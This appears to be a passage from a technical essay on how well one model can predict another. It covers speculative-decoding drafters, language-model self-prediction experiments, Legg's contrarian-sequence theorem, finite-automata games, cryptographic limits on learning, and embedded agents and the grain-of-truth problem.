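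The practical check also gives the formula only limited support. For a 13-billion-parameter target, the formula recommends an OPT drafter of about 117 million parameters, and the smallest one tested had 125 million. It was the fastest, taking 2.5 seconds for 250 tokens, compared with 3.7, 3.5 and 4.4 seconds for the larger ones. The smallest drafter was also the fastest in the two Qwen families. These results fit the formula, but they would equally fit a rule that smaller is always better, because finding an optimum requires testing drafters both smaller and larger than it.

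Even if a law of this kind were correct, it would describe the best tradeoff between accuracy and speed. It wouldn't show that a model a few hundred times smaller predicts its target well. The procedure accepts 71% of the guesses OPT-125M makes for OPT-66B, which is over 500 times larger. That rate is useful for saving time, but a run of ten guesses is accepted in full only about 3% of the time.

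### Guessing what a model would choose

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) asked models about their own behaviour in hypothetical situations. In a typical question, the model sees the start of a sentence and has to predict the second character of the continuation it would write. In others, it predicts whether the next number it would give in a sequence is even, or whether it would pick the option that brings in more money. The model has to answer without writing out any reasoning. The experimenters then run it on the original prompt to see what it does.

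The experiment tested whether a model has access to facts about itself that others can't learn from watching it. One model was trained on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, and a second was trained on 30,000 examples of the first model's behaviour. Both were then tested on new kinds of prompts. In the table, GPT-4o is generally the more capable of the two models.

| Behaviour to predict | Predicted by Llama 3.1 70B | Predicted by GPT-4o |
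|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B's answers | 48.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-4o's answers | 36.6% | 49.4% |
| Whether Llama 70B gives in when questioned | 74.5% | 76.5% |

In the first two rows, each model predicts itself much better than the other one does. GPT-4o's greater ability didn't help it predict Llama. More examples helped only a little, and its accuracy levelled off at 35.2%. Llama, the weaker model, also predicted GPT-4o poorly. Its 36.6% accuracy was probably only a few points better than always naming the most common answer, since GPT-4o's 32.6% on itself before any training was only slightly better than that.

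Binder and colleagues suggest that a model predicts itself by simulation. To predict the second character of its answer, for example, it would compute the answer internally and then pick out that character. This would explain why the models failed at questions about longer answers, such as the name of the main character in a story they would write, since a model can't compose a whole story before producing its first token. It also fits an experiment in which further training changed GPT-4o's behaviour. The model's predictions then matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7%, although nobody had trained it to predict the new behaviour.

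A model predicting another model can't use this method. The second character of the other model's next word has only a few dozen possible values, but predicting it is nearly as hard as predicting the whole word. The predictor therefore needs a detailed copy of the other model's behavior in its own weights.

The last row of the table covers a different sort of behaviour: whether Llama changes its answer when somebody asks "Are you sure?" Both models predicted this far better than the 50% expected from guessing, and the outsider did at least as well as Llama itself. Whether a model changes its answer probably depends on things any capable model can learn to recognise, such as how difficult the question is.

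### Does a model know itself best?

Later studies disagree about how general the self-prediction advantage is. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found it in three more tasks. In the first, a model had to describe what kind of input activates a given feature of the target model, Llama-3.1-8B. A feature is a direction in a model's internal activity, and one might become active for the names of cities, for example. A judge model scored each description by its similarity to a reference.

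| Model that describes the features of Llama-3.1-8B | Score |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B itself | 76.2 |
| Llama-3-8B, its predecessor | 77.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, with an untrained translation of the features | 63.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, with a pretrained translation | 74.1 |

The 70-billion-parameter model did worse than the target, despite being almost nine times as large. But the target's predecessor did just as well as the target, so being similar to the target seems to matter more than being the target. Much of the larger model's disadvantage came from having to translate the target's internal numbers into its own format, and a better translation removed most of that disadvantage. Li, Guo and colleagues also conclude that a model explains another one better the more alike their internal activity is.

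Another of their tasks concerns outward behaviour. Qwen3-8B answers a multiple-choice question that comes with a hint, such as "Hint: B". The predictor has to say whether the answer would change without the hint, and if so, to what. After training, Qwen3-8B got both parts right for itself 83.4% of the time, and Llama-3.1-8B got them right for Qwen 58.1% of the time. Part of this task is again reproducing an answer, because a predictor can work out the hint's effect by answering the question without it. The predictor needs Qwen's answer for this, and Llama's own answer may differ.

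Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, found that models had no consistent advantage in predicting their own behaviour. They collected nine kinds of questions about a model's behaviour, such as whether an edit to the prompt would change its answer and how often its code would use a certain function. They then trained models to answer such questions and had them predict each other. Qwen was better than the weaker Llama at predicting how likely an edit was to change Llama's answer. They conclude that success depends at least as much on the predictor's general ability as on whether the behaviour is its own. They did find a self-prediction advantage for one pair of models, Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B, so their results limit the earlier finding but don't overturn it.

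Their examples also show that a model may have little advantage in predicting itself. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both solved a school mathematics problem whose answer is 623. Both predicted that adding a short misleading statement wouldn't change their answer, but after the experimenters added it, GPT-5.5 answered 622 in nine of ten attempts and Gemini did so in all ten. On questions of this type, several small and medium-sized models beat simple guessing by a wider margin than some of the strongest models did. A model that can simulate a single word can't necessarily simulate a whole solution, and it may have wrong information about how it usually behaves.

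*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) studies predictions of a model's behaviour in ordinary conversations. A predictor reads a conversation and a proposed edit to it, and estimates whether the edit would change the behaviour. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misdescribed the numbers that a small program could return. It made this mistake in 26 of 30 attempts when the program's two parameters were named max and min, and in 1 of 30 when they were renamed a and b.

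The predictors were strong models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and the targets were weaker. Karvonen and colleagues gave the predictors three tools that translate a target's internal activity into words or lists of features, but none of them improved predictions over reading the conversation alone. This is only weak evidence that the internals contain nothing useful, because the tools' output rarely included statements of cause and effect. For one tool, a judge found an explicit one in only 0.6% of the cases where the edit mattered.

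When building the test, Karvonen and colleagues left out behaviour that changed for no apparent reason. For example, a model might call a story's heroine Sarah but switch to Anna after a trivial change to the prompt. The researchers don't expect anything a person could currently say about the model to predict such changes. The self-prediction advantage is most plausible for these details, which only the model's own computation determines. Karvonen and colleagues report that including these cases didn't change their conclusion about the tools.

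The findings are easier to reconcile when grouped by what the predictor has to know. A model predicts itself better than other models do mainly when the prediction requires a particular word, a particular answer or an internal state. When the prediction depends on regularities that many models share, this advantage shrinks or disappears, and stronger predictors tend to do better. Differences in method may also explain some of the disagreement. Binder and colleagues required an immediate answer, while the example questions of Zeng and colleagues let the model write out its reasons first, which gives general knowledge more opportunity to help.

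### Weak predictors and strong targets

In these experiments the forecaster is usually at least as capable as its target. The clearest exception is Llama's predictions of GPT-4o. Llama-3.1-8B's predictions of Qwen3-8B are another if Qwen is the stronger model, as it was for Zeng and colleagues. In both cases the Llama model was much worse at predicting the target than the target was at predicting itself. But both cases involve questions that reward reproducing the target's own words or answers, so they provide little evidence about how well a weak model can forecast a strong one's broader choices.

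Chess is a different kind of test, because strong programs play well largely by searching through many possible continuations. In 2024, Ruoss and colleagues used the chess engine Stockfish 16 to evaluate the moves in positions from 10 million games, then trained a network with 270 million parameters to predict these evaluations. The network played the move with the highest predicted evaluation, without searching. It reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against humans on the website Lichess, the level of a very strong grandmaster.

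Here the predictor's disadvantage is running time, since it has to estimate in one step what the engine works out by searching. For most practical purposes it succeeds. But a rating measures how well the network plays, and is a weaker measure of how often it chooses the engine's move. In many positions several moves win, so the network can miss the engine's choice without losing anything, while in others the game depends on a single move that can be found only by searching. Ruoss and colleagues concluded that a perfect imitation of the engine was still out of reach.

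### How choices can become easier to predict while words become harder

Part of the explanation is mathematical. Grouping outcomes never reduces the overlap of two distributions, and it increases the overlap whenever the errors within a group cancel out. Suppose that in the three-token example A and B are two ways of saying yes and C means no. The teacher assigns yes a probability of 0.7 + 0.2 = 0.9, and the student assigns it 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.9. Their overlap is 0.9 on words but 1 on the choice between yes and no.

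Another reason is that capable models make fewer arbitrary mistakes. Suppose a model picks the better of two options with probability 1/(1 + e^(−β)), where β measures how reliably it recognises the better option. Suppose also that the stronger model writes out much more reasoning before it answers. The numbers below are only illustrative.

| | Weak target | Strong target |
|---|---|---|
| β | 0.5 | 3 |
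| Chance that it picks the better option | 62% | 95% |
| Length of its answer | 20 tokens | 500 tokens |
| Chance of acceptance per token | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Chance that a draft of the whole answer survives | 12% | 7 in a trillion |

A forecaster that always predicts the target will choose the better option is right 62% of the time for the weak target and 95% for the strong one. Each word of the strong target's text is also easier to guess than the weak target's, but predicting the full text is practically impossible.

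But the forecaster has to know which option is better. If it can tell only 70% of the time, its accuracy rises from 55% for the weak target to 68% for the strong one, and can never exceed 70%. The forecaster's own ability therefore limits how much it gains from the target's competence, which may be one reason general ability mattered so much in the experiments of Zeng and colleagues. Similarly, a chess beginner who knows that an engine plays well still can't name its next move in a difficult position. The beginner can confidently predict only something less specific, such as that the engine will win.

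Sometimes a forecaster can do without such judgement by inferring what the target believes. Suppose somebody offers a model a ticket that pays 1 if it rains tomorrow, at five different prices. To make money, the model should buy whenever the price is below the probability it gives to rain.

| Price | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent model | buys | buys | buys | declines | declines |
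| Inconsistent model | buys | declines | buys | declines | buys |

A single inferred belief, that the probability of rain is about 0.6, accounts for all five of the consistent model's choices, but no single belief accounts for more than three of the inconsistent model's. To predict the consistent model, the forecaster needs only this probability, which it can estimate from a few earlier choices. It doesn't need its own view of the weather or any knowledge of how either model works.

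In a September 2026 result that fits this picture, a very simple model with one inferred belief predicted the decisions of capable models better than those of weak models. The comparison used the same forecaster for every target, so it concerns how regular the targets are. It gives no reason to think that a simple forecaster could also predict the words in which capable models explain their decisions, or decisions that depend on many beliefs at once. The result is also an average, so it doesn't rule out cases in which the target follows a rule that no small predictor can represent.

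The regularity also depends on what the target is trying to achieve. A competent model's purchases are predictable because being predictable does not disadvantage it. In rock-paper-scissors, an observer can learn a weak player's habits, but an ideal player chooses each move at random with equal probability. As a player approaches this ideal, a forecaster's chance of predicting the next move falls toward one in three, regardless of the forecaster's size or how well it knows the player's strategy.

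## How large a predictor must be

An ideal rock-paper-scissors player chooses at random, so no predictor can guess its moves better than chance. If the target is deterministic, a predictor with a copy of its program and enough time can run the program and get every move right. How much smaller than its target a predictor can be and still succeed is a harder question, and the answer depends on whether size means description length, running time, memory or the number of neurons.

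### The sequence that always does the opposite

Legg (2006) studies predictors of infinite sequences of 0s and 1s in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* One program writes the sequence bit by bit, and the predictor is another program that reads the bits so far and predicts the next one. The predictor has unlimited time, memory and data, and it counts as learning the sequence if it makes only finitely many mistakes. The complexity K of a sequence or a predictor is the length in bits of the shortest program for it.

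For every predictor p there is a contrarian sequence, on which all of p's guesses are wrong. Each bit is the opposite of what p guesses after seeing the bits before it. Suppose p guesses whichever bit has been more common so far, and guesses 0 when there is a tie. Its contrarian sequence is 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, alternating forever, which a different predictor could easily guess.

A program for the contrarian sequence needs only p itself and a few lines of code that run p, flip its guess and write down the result. If those lines take c bits, the sequence's complexity is at most K(p) + c, where c is the same for every predictor. Legg's theorem follows in four steps:

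1. Suppose p learns every sequence of complexity at most n.
2. It doesn't learn its own contrarian sequence, so that sequence has a complexity above n.
3. The contrarian sequence has a complexity of at most K(p) + c.
4. Therefore K(p) is greater than n − c.

A predictor that can learn everything up to a given complexity must be about that complex itself, even with unlimited time and data.

This bound is nearly the best possible, because Legg also describes a predictor that learns every sequence of complexity at most n and whose own complexity is only slightly above n. It runs all programs of up to n bits in parallel, picks one whose output matches the sequence so far, and predicts that program's next bit. Some programs eventually stop producing output, and no general method can tell which. The predictor's code therefore includes the number of programs that never stop producing output. Once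 that many programs have written enough bits, the predictor stops waiting for the others. For n = 1,000, this number takes about 1,021 bits, and the rest of the code has a fixed length.

A single sequence can also require a complex predictor. A combined predictor can copy, at every step, the guess of whichever predictor shorter than n bits has made the fewest mistakes so far. In its contrarian sequence, every term differs from the combined predictor's guess, so the predictor it copies is always wrong. The mistakes of all the short predictors therefore grow without limit, and none of them learns the sequence, although the sequence's own complexity is only slightly above n.

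Predicting probabilities instead of single bits doesn't help, because the target can compute which bit the predictor rates less likely and output that one. The predictor's surprise is therefore at least ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, on every bit. If a Bayesian learner gave its own contrarian sequence a prior weight of one in a thousand, its total surprise on that sequence could never exceed about 6.9 nats, yet it exceeds that limit within ten bits. Any other positive weight eventually leads to the same contradiction. A Bayesian learner whose probabilities a program can compute therefore never has a grain of truth, meaning a positive prior weight, for its own contrarian sequence.

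### Time to run the other program

With unlimited time, a short predictor can learn many sequences. Legg gives a single short program that learns every sequence whose first n bits some program can write in fewer than 2^n steps, for all sufficiently large n. After seeing n bits, it runs every program of up to n bits for 2^(n+1) steps, keeps those that match the bits so far, and uses the first of them in a fixed order to predict the next bit. So only sequences too slow for any real machine to compute require a long predictor. But the method takes up to about 4 trillion steps after 20 bits and 5 × 10^30 after 50.

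If the predictor already has the target's program, it can run the program instead of searching for it. Whether it predicts correctly then depends on which of the two has more running time. Suppose a predictor takes 1 second per guess. A target that has the predictor's code and 1.1 seconds per bit on an equally fast computer can run the predictor and output the opposite bit. A different predictor, with the target's code and 1.2 seconds per guess, can run that target, including its copy of the first predictor, and always be right. Legg notes that the proof of the theorem works equally well for running time, memory or any other resource, as long as flipping a bit takes little of that resource.

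The time hierarchy theorem, which Hartmanis and Stearns first proved in 1965, applies the same trick to all fast programs at once. Let f(n) be a time limit that depends on the length n of a question. For any reasonable f, there is a yes-or-no problem that some program solves in time proportional to f(n) · log f(n), but that no program solves in time that grows more slowly than f(n). In the proof, each question is the text of a program. The solver runs that program on the program's own text for a limited number of steps and gives the opposite answer. The factor of log f(n) comes from the extra time it takes to run another program while counting its steps.

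If the target is such a solver, a predictor whose running time grows more slowly than f(n) must sometimes be wrong about its answers, while a predictor with time for f(n) · log f(n) steps can run the solver itself. The theorem doesn't establish how often the faster predictor is wrong, so its mistakes could be extremely rare. The contrarian sequence makes a predictor fail at every step, but only the predictor whose code it contains.

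### Matching pennies with limited memory

In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails in every round. The predictor wins a point if the coins match and loses one if they differ. The other player, the target, can hold the predictor to an average of zero by flipping a fair coin every time. In *Repeated Games with Finite Automata*, Ben-Porath (1991) studies play when both players have limited memory and the game goes on forever.

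Each player uses a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states. The current state determines the automaton's move, and that state and the opponent's move determine the next state. Ben-Porath measures an automaton's size by its number of states. An automaton cannot randomize during play, but each player can choose its automaton at random beforehand.

A predictor built for a known n-state automaton needs only n states, because it can go through the same states as its target and always make the matching move. A predictor needs more states only if it must identify the automaton during play.

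Ben-Porath's main theorem concerns a repeated game between a predictor with Q(n) states and a target with n states. If Q(n) is at least n and ln Q(n)/n tends to 0 as n grows, the value of the repeated game tends to the value of a single round. In matching pennies, the predictor's accuracy therefore tends to 50%. Polynomial growth satisfies the condition, so even a predictor with n^100 states gains no advantage in the limit.

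To prove this, Ben-Porath uses a target that repeats a list of n coin flips forever, whatever the predictor does. The flips are made in advance, and the target has one state for each. The predictor receives the whole list on the first pass but can't store it. With a billion states, it can store only about 30 bits, because 2^30 is about a billion.

The predictor starts each pass through the list in one of its Q states. From a given starting state, each guess depends only on earlier flips, so it has a 50% chance of being right, independently of the other guesses. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that more than a fraction ½ + ε of the n guesses are right is at most e^(−2ε²n). The chance that at least one of the Q starting states does this well is at most Q · e^(−2ε²n), which tends to 0 if ln Q grows more slowly than n. The table applies this bound to a predictor with n³ states.

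| Target's states | Predictor's states | Bits the predictor can store | Accuracy it has at most a 1% chance of exceeding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10^6 | 20 | about 80% |
| 1,000 | 10^9 | 30 | about 61% |
| 10,000 | 10^12 | 40 | about 54% |
| 1,000,000 | 10^18 | 60 | about 50.5% |

The theorem is about the limit, and for small n the bound leaves room for a considerable advantage.

Ben-Porath also proves that a much larger predictor can exploit any n-state target. The predictor starts with the first automaton on a list of all possible n-state automata and plays the best reply to it. When the target makes a move that doesn't fit, the predictor switches to another automaton that fits every move so far. It can be wrong at most once for each automaton on the list, and then it wins every round. In matching pennies, the predictor needs at most 2^n · n^(2n+2) states.

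*Playing odds and evens with finite automata* (Makarov, 2020) reduces this to 2^n times a polynomial. The predictor doesn't need to account for everything about its target, only for how the target behaves as long as the predictor keeps guessing correctly. For n = 10, the number of possibilities falls from about 10^24 to about 20,000.

Makarov also proves that no predictor with many fewer than 2^n states can win almost every round against every n-state target. Some targets cycle through a ring of n states while losing, and their moves around the ring can form any pattern. To keep winning, the predictor needs a separate ring of at least n states for each pattern. When n is 10, there are 99 different patterns, not counting rotations and repetitions of shorter patterns, so the predictor needs at least 990 states.

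*Complexity and Effective Prediction* (Neyman and Spencer, 2008) examines predictor sizes close to 2^n when the predictor can also choose its automaton at random.

| Predictor's states | Accuracy for large n |
|---|---|
| n³, or any Q(n) for which ln Q(n)/n tends to 0 | tends to 50% |
| 1.999^n | close to 100% but stays below it |
| 2.001^n | tends to 100% |

A predictor's accuracy does not jump suddenly at 2^n states. How accurate a predictor with, for example, 1.5^n states can be was still an open problem when the paper was written.

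An automaton with 2^n states needs only n bits of memory, so the exponential requirement is less extreme than it sounds. An ordinary computer easily has enough memory to exploit a target with a thousand states. During play, the predictor has to discover and store the arbitrary choices, or coin flips, built into the target's design, so it needs about one bit of working memory for each.

### Small rules that are infeasible to learn

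Trying every possible automaton takes too long even for small targets, since the predictor might make 10^24 mistakes before finding the right ten-state automaton. A cleverer method might find it sooner, but *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata* (Kearns and Valiant, 1994) shows that for some kinds of simple rules, probably no method is fast enough.

Their argument relies on public-key encryption, in which anyone can encrypt a message but only the owner of a secret key can decrypt it. In the RSA system, the public key includes N, the product of two secret primes. In a toy example with N = 3 × 11 = 33, the encrypted form of a number x is the remainder when x³ is divided by 33. The learner is given the encrypted number and has to predict whether x was odd.

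| Encrypted number | 8 | 27 | 31 | 26 | 18 | 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Was x odd? | no | yes | no | yes | no | yes |

Someone who knows the two primes can work out that raising the encrypted number to the 7th power undoes the encryption. For example, 26^7 leaves a remainder of 5, so x was 5 and the answer is yes. The rule is short, and anyone can produce as many examples as they like by choosing x and encrypting it. But when the primes are hundreds of digits long, nobody knows a feasible way to find the rule without knowing them. A learner that found the rule from examples, or did even slightly better than guessing, could break the encryption.

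Kearns and Valiant prove that a polynomial-time learning algorithm that always did noticeably better than guessing on any one of three simple classes of rules could be used to break RSA and solve two other problems that cryptographers consider intractable. The classes are formulas built from "and", "or" and "not", finite automata, and shallow threshold circuits, which are a simplified kind of neural network. The result holds whatever form the learner's hypothesis takes, as long as evaluating it is feasible, so a larger student wouldn't help.

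The approximation error here is zero, because the correct rule is in the class. The estimation error is also easy to control. A 2,048-bit N has fewer than 2^2048 possible secret exponents, so by the formula for finite classes, 142,000 examples are enough to ensure, with 99% probability, that any exponent that fits them all is wrong at most 1% of the time. All of the difficulty is in finding that exponent, which is a matter of optimization error. A different training method might remove such an error in ordinary networks, but no feasible method can do so here if the cryptographic assumptions are right.

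A student in distillation can also choose which inputs to give its teacher. According to *When Won't Membership Queries Help?*, choosing the inputs does not make formulas or shallow threshold circuits feasible to learn, under similar assumptions. The teacher's probabilities wouldn't help in these examples either, because a teacher that is certain of every answer adds no information by giving probabilities. Choosing the inputs does help with finite automata, for which Angluin had already found an efficient learning algorithm that uses chosen inputs.

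Kearns and Valiant's theorem shows that a target's small size doesn't guarantee that a larger learner can find it. It doesn't show that most formulas or networks are hard to learn, because Kearns and Valiant require a learner to succeed on every rule in the class and every distribution of inputs.

### The best a narrower network can do

For one simple kind of neural network, we can calculate how well a smaller network can match a larger one. Şimşek, Bendjeddou and colleagues (2023), in *Should Under-parameterized Student Networks Copy or Average Teacher Weights?*, study a teacher with one hidden layer of k neurons and a student with n, where n is smaller than k. Each neuron multiplies the inputs by its weights, adds the results and passes the sum through an S-shaped curve. The teacher's output is the sum of its neurons' outputs, while the student can give each neuron a different weight in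 its sum.

The calculation relies on the assumptions that the inputs are independent random numbers from a bell curve and that the teacher's neurons have perpendicular weight vectors of length 1, so each neuron responds to a different aspect of the input. The error is the average squared difference between the two outputs over all possible inputs, so there is no estimation error.

Şimşek and colleagues prove that the best student with a single neuron points in the average direction of all the teacher's neurons. Its error is

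L(k) = (2/π) · [k · arcsin(1/2) − k² · arcsin(1/(2k))]

For a ten-neuron teacher, this gives an error of 0.149. A student that always outputs zero would have an error of 10/3, so the single neuron removes more than 95% of it. The S-shaped curve is nearly straight in the middle, so one neuron can reproduce the sum of ten such responses quite well.

A student with several neurons can copy some of the teacher's neurons exactly and use each of its other neurons to stand in for a group of the teacher's remaining neurons. The table shows some of the options for four student neurons and ten teacher neurons.

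| What the student does | Error |
|---|---|
| Copies four neurons and ignores six | 2.000 |
| Averages groups of three, three, two and two | 0.128 |
| Copies two and averages two groups of four | 0.114 |
| Copies three and averages the other seven | 0.103 |

Şimşek and colleagues prove that the best pattern of this kind is always the last one, in which a student with n neurons copies n − 1 of the teacher's neurons and uses its remaining neuron to average all the others. This gives an error of L(k − n + 1). They conjecture that no other arrangement does better when the student is much narrower than the teacher. The formula is therefore the exact approximation error for a one-neuron student, but for wider students it is proven only as an upper limit.

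They also trained students from 20 random starting points for each combination of sizes. When the student had less than about 46% as many neurons as the teacher, training always found the copy-and-average solution. Above about 60%, it always found a solution in which each student neuron roughly copies a different teacher neuron. This second solution is slightly better than copy-and-average above about 75%, but worse below that. So between about 60% and 75%, training always missed a better solution that the student could represent. This is optimization error, and it occurred even though training used the exact expected error rather than a sample.

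Training networks with ReLU neurons, which are more common in practice, led to similar solutions, but the error of a one-neuron student grows much faster as the teacher gets wider. Şimşek and colleagues leave open whether their results hold for teachers whose neurons overlap or differ in importance.

### Targets that are not worst cases

The theorems about description length and running time require a predictor to handle every target up to some size, but an individual target can be much easier to predict. Suppose a sequence repeats the same million random bits forever. Its shortest program is about a million bits long, but a few lines of code can learn to predict it by looking for the shortest repeating pattern that fits the bits so far. Legg uses sequences like this to show that, at every level of complexity, there are some targets a simple predictor can learn. The predictor's program can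 be short because it gets the million bits by observing the target, though it needs enough memory to store them.

Ben-Porath's target also repeats a random list, which doesn't depend on the predictor. A target can therefore be hard to predict without being designed to defeat its predictor, as long as it contains more arbitrary detail than the predictor can store. Some of what a large language model has memorised may be such detail, for example the names and dates in little-known articles.

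The size of the errors also matters. The one-neuron student can't represent its ten-neuron teacher, yet it comes close on most inputs. Showing that the target lies outside a predictor's hypothesis class establishes that there is some error, but not how large it is on ordinary inputs. For language models, the only way to find out so far is to measure it. The acceptance rates of small drafters are one such measurement. If every token of a target's text had been an independent random choice among thousands, the target would have accepted almost none of the drafters' guesses.

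The contrarian argument applies to fewer situations than the other results do, because the target needs access to the predictor's code, or a good model of it, and enough time to use it. A teacher in ordinary distillation doesn't meet these conditions, since its training is over before the student exists. An opponent in a game may meet them, and also has a reason to do the opposite of what the predictor expects.

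## Why a learner among equals may be unable to hold the true environment

Even without a contrarian opponent trying to defeat its predictions, a learner may face an environment containing people, companies or programs as complicated as itself. A correct model of that environment would seemingly have to include all of them.

### The argument

Demski and Garrabrant make a general version of this argument in *Embedded World-Models*, a chapter of MIRI's *Embedded Agency*. An agent larger than its environment can hold an exact model of it and of every other way it might be. An agent that is part of its environment can't do this in any straightforward way, because a complete model of the environment would include a complete model of the agent, which would be as large as the agent and leave no room for the rest. Other agents add to the difficulty, since agents that share a world can't all be larger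 than it.

For a learner among equals, the argument has three premises:

1. The environment contains agents at least as complex as the learner.
2. A hypothesis about the environment is true only if it reproduces the environment's behaviour, including the behaviour of those agents.
3. The learner cannot hold and run a hypothesis that large.

If all three are correct, the true environment is not in the learner's hypothesis class. The problem is then not realizable, so guarantees that assume realizability no longer apply. More data doesn't help, because the class contains no correct hypothesis to find.

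A learner's computing power is limited because the learner is part of its environment. In Orseau and Ring's *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012), the environment computes the agent, much as one machine might run many programs, so the agent can't have more memory or computing power than the environment offers. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) also assumes that the environment simulates the agent. Orseau and Ring define the best agent as the starting program, up to some maximum length, with the highest expected utility. Demski and Garrabrant object that only a designer who views the world from outside could choose that program. The definition doesn't explain what an agent inside the world should believe.

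A learner's hypothesis class can also exclude its equal for reasons other than the learner's limited size. AIXI, the idealised agent with unlimited computing power, considers every environment whose probabilities a program can approximate from below. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* explains that AIXI's own behaviour doesn't meet this condition. AIXI is more powerful than every environment it considers, so if the true environment contains a second AIXI, that environment is not among its hypotheses.

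### Peers that share code

A thousand peers, each as complex as the learner, may together be less than a thousand times as complex as the learner. Suppose 1,000 peers are copies of one language model whose weights take up 16 billion bits, and each has a different conversation of 100,000 bits in memory. Describing every copy separately would take 16 trillion bits, but listing the weights once and then all the conversations takes only 16.1 billion.

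If the learner is another copy of the same model, it needs to store even less. It can represent each peer as its own program applied to that peer's conversation, so the only new information is the 100 million bits of conversations. The peers' description length is not an obstacle when they resemble the learner closely enough.

Sharing code doesn't save running time, though. To predict a copy exactly, the learner generally has to run the same computation as the copy. If 1,000 copies each run as fast as the learner, it needs 1,000 seconds to work out what they will all do in one second. One run can predict several copies only if they are in the same situation.

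Most peers are also similar but not identical. Two companies may train models on much the same text and end up with many shared habits but different word choices. A learner could predict the shared habits from its own, but a hypothesis that reproduces both models exactly must also include the details that differ between them.

### What a true hypothesis has to reproduce

In *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) define a subjective environment for each agent, which combines the rules of the world with the other agents' strategies and averages over everything the agent never observes. A learner's hypothesis is true if it gives the right probability for each possible next observation, whatever the learner has done so far. It need not reproduce the peers' behaviour or describe how they work inside.

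An agent's behavior can be much simpler to describe than the agent itself. An ideal rock-paper-scissors player may have a brain with 86 billion neurons, but a learner that sees only the player's moves can hold a one-line hypothesis that is exactly true, namely that each move has a probability of one third.

However, a learner with a narrow view of its peers can still have a complex subjective environment. Legg's contrarian sequences reach the predictor one bit at a time, yet no simple predictor can learn all of them. A long conversation can also reveal much of what distinguishes a peer from others. So the premise should be that a true hypothesis has to reproduce whatever part of the peers' complexity shows up in the learner's observations. That part may be very small in a game with a few moves, but it may include most of the peers' complexity in an exchange of long written texts.

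A learner may not need a true hypothesis to choose well. Suppose it makes one decision, with a reward between 0 and 1, and for every available action its predicted probabilities overlap with the true ones by at least 1 − ε. Its estimate of each action's expected reward is then wrong by at most ε, so the action it rates highest is at most 2ε worse than the best action. With an overlap of 0.95, it loses at most 0.1 in expected reward.

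This is useful where peers' broad choices are predictable but their exact words are not. However, it doesn't replace realizability. In a realizable problem, the learner can eventually find the truth from data. Here, someone must first establish that the model is close to the truth, including about the results of actions the learner has never tried.

### Being part of the world and being smaller than it

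Some readers of the argument have objected that being part of the world does not necessarily make the learner smaller than the world. They point out that an exact model of the world need not contain an explicit copy of the learner. It may contain a differently written program that behaves in the same way, and the learner may not recognise that program as itself. A program can also work with a complete description of itself. Quines, for example, are programs that print their own text.

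The same critics argue that a part can take longer to describe than the whole. For example, a few lines of code can print every whole number in turn, but almost any million-digit number on that list takes about a million digits to specify. The world might be like this if simple laws and a simple starting state produced everything in it, including agents whose descriptions are very long.

A learner in such a world could hold the true laws, but to predict its own observations it would also have to know where in the world it is. On the list of numbers, a learner at a million-digit number needs a million digits to state its position. In general, even if the laws are short, the laws and the learner's position together take at least about as many bits as the shortest description of what it observes. The learner could find its position from experience. If its prior treated all million-digit positions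 as equally likely, it would have a grain of truth, but it might incur up to 2.3 million nats of surprise before it learned where it was.

These objections refute the claim that a learner can't hold a true hypothesis about a world that contains it, but they don't show that the learner can run one. Suppose the learner has nine peers as fast as itself, and their computations allow no shortcuts. It needs nine seconds to work out one second of their behaviour, so after an hour it has worked out only the first 400 seconds. A Bayesian learner gives a hypothesis credit by comparing its predictions with what happened, so a hypothesis too slow to produce any predictions gets none. The true hypothesis can still get credit for those 400 seconds, but its predictions always come too late to be useful, and the delay grows as it runs.

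Demski and Garrabrant use the term "logical uncertainty" for a learner's uncertainty about the consequences of its own beliefs. Standard Bayesian theory cannot represent this uncertainty because it assumes the learner knows all those consequences.

The premise that a true hypothesis is too large therefore holds best when size is measured by running time and the learner can't predict its peers' behaviour faster than they produce it. The time hierarchy theorem shows that some programs allow little or no shortcut, but not that people or language models are among them.

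### Learners that predict each other

Peers may also be trying to predict the learner. If two learners each predict the other by running its program, neither finishes, because each simulation must run another.

Stopping the simulation early doesn't solve the problem. In matching pennies, the matcher wants the two coins to match and the mismatcher wants them to differ. Each starts by assuming that the other will show heads. At each further step in the table, a player chooses the best reply to what the other would show with one step fewer.

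| Steps of reasoning | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matcher shows | heads | heads | tails | tails | heads |
| Mismatcher shows | heads | tails | tails | heads | heads |

After four steps the pattern starts again, so more reasoning never leads to an answer that lasts.

Game theorists avoid this loop with the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only its own. In matching pennies, the only equilibrium is for both players to toss a fair coin. Demski and Garrabrant note that this approach makes the players' beliefs consistent by assuming that each player knows the others' strategies. It doesn't explain how the players could have learned those strategies.

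*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) restates Kalai and Lehrer's 1993 proof that learning can lead to equilibrium under certain conditions. The players repeat the same game forever, see every move, and know their own payoffs. Each starts with a belief about the others' strategies and always plays a best reply to it. If every player's belief has a grain of truth, the players learn to predict each other, and their play comes close to an equilibrium in which no one could gain more than a small amount ε by changing strategy.

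It is hard to find beliefs that meet the condition, because the other player is also choosing a best reply. The set of strategies the players consider possible must therefore contain the best replies to beliefs about that set. Finding a large set with this property is known as the grain of truth problem.

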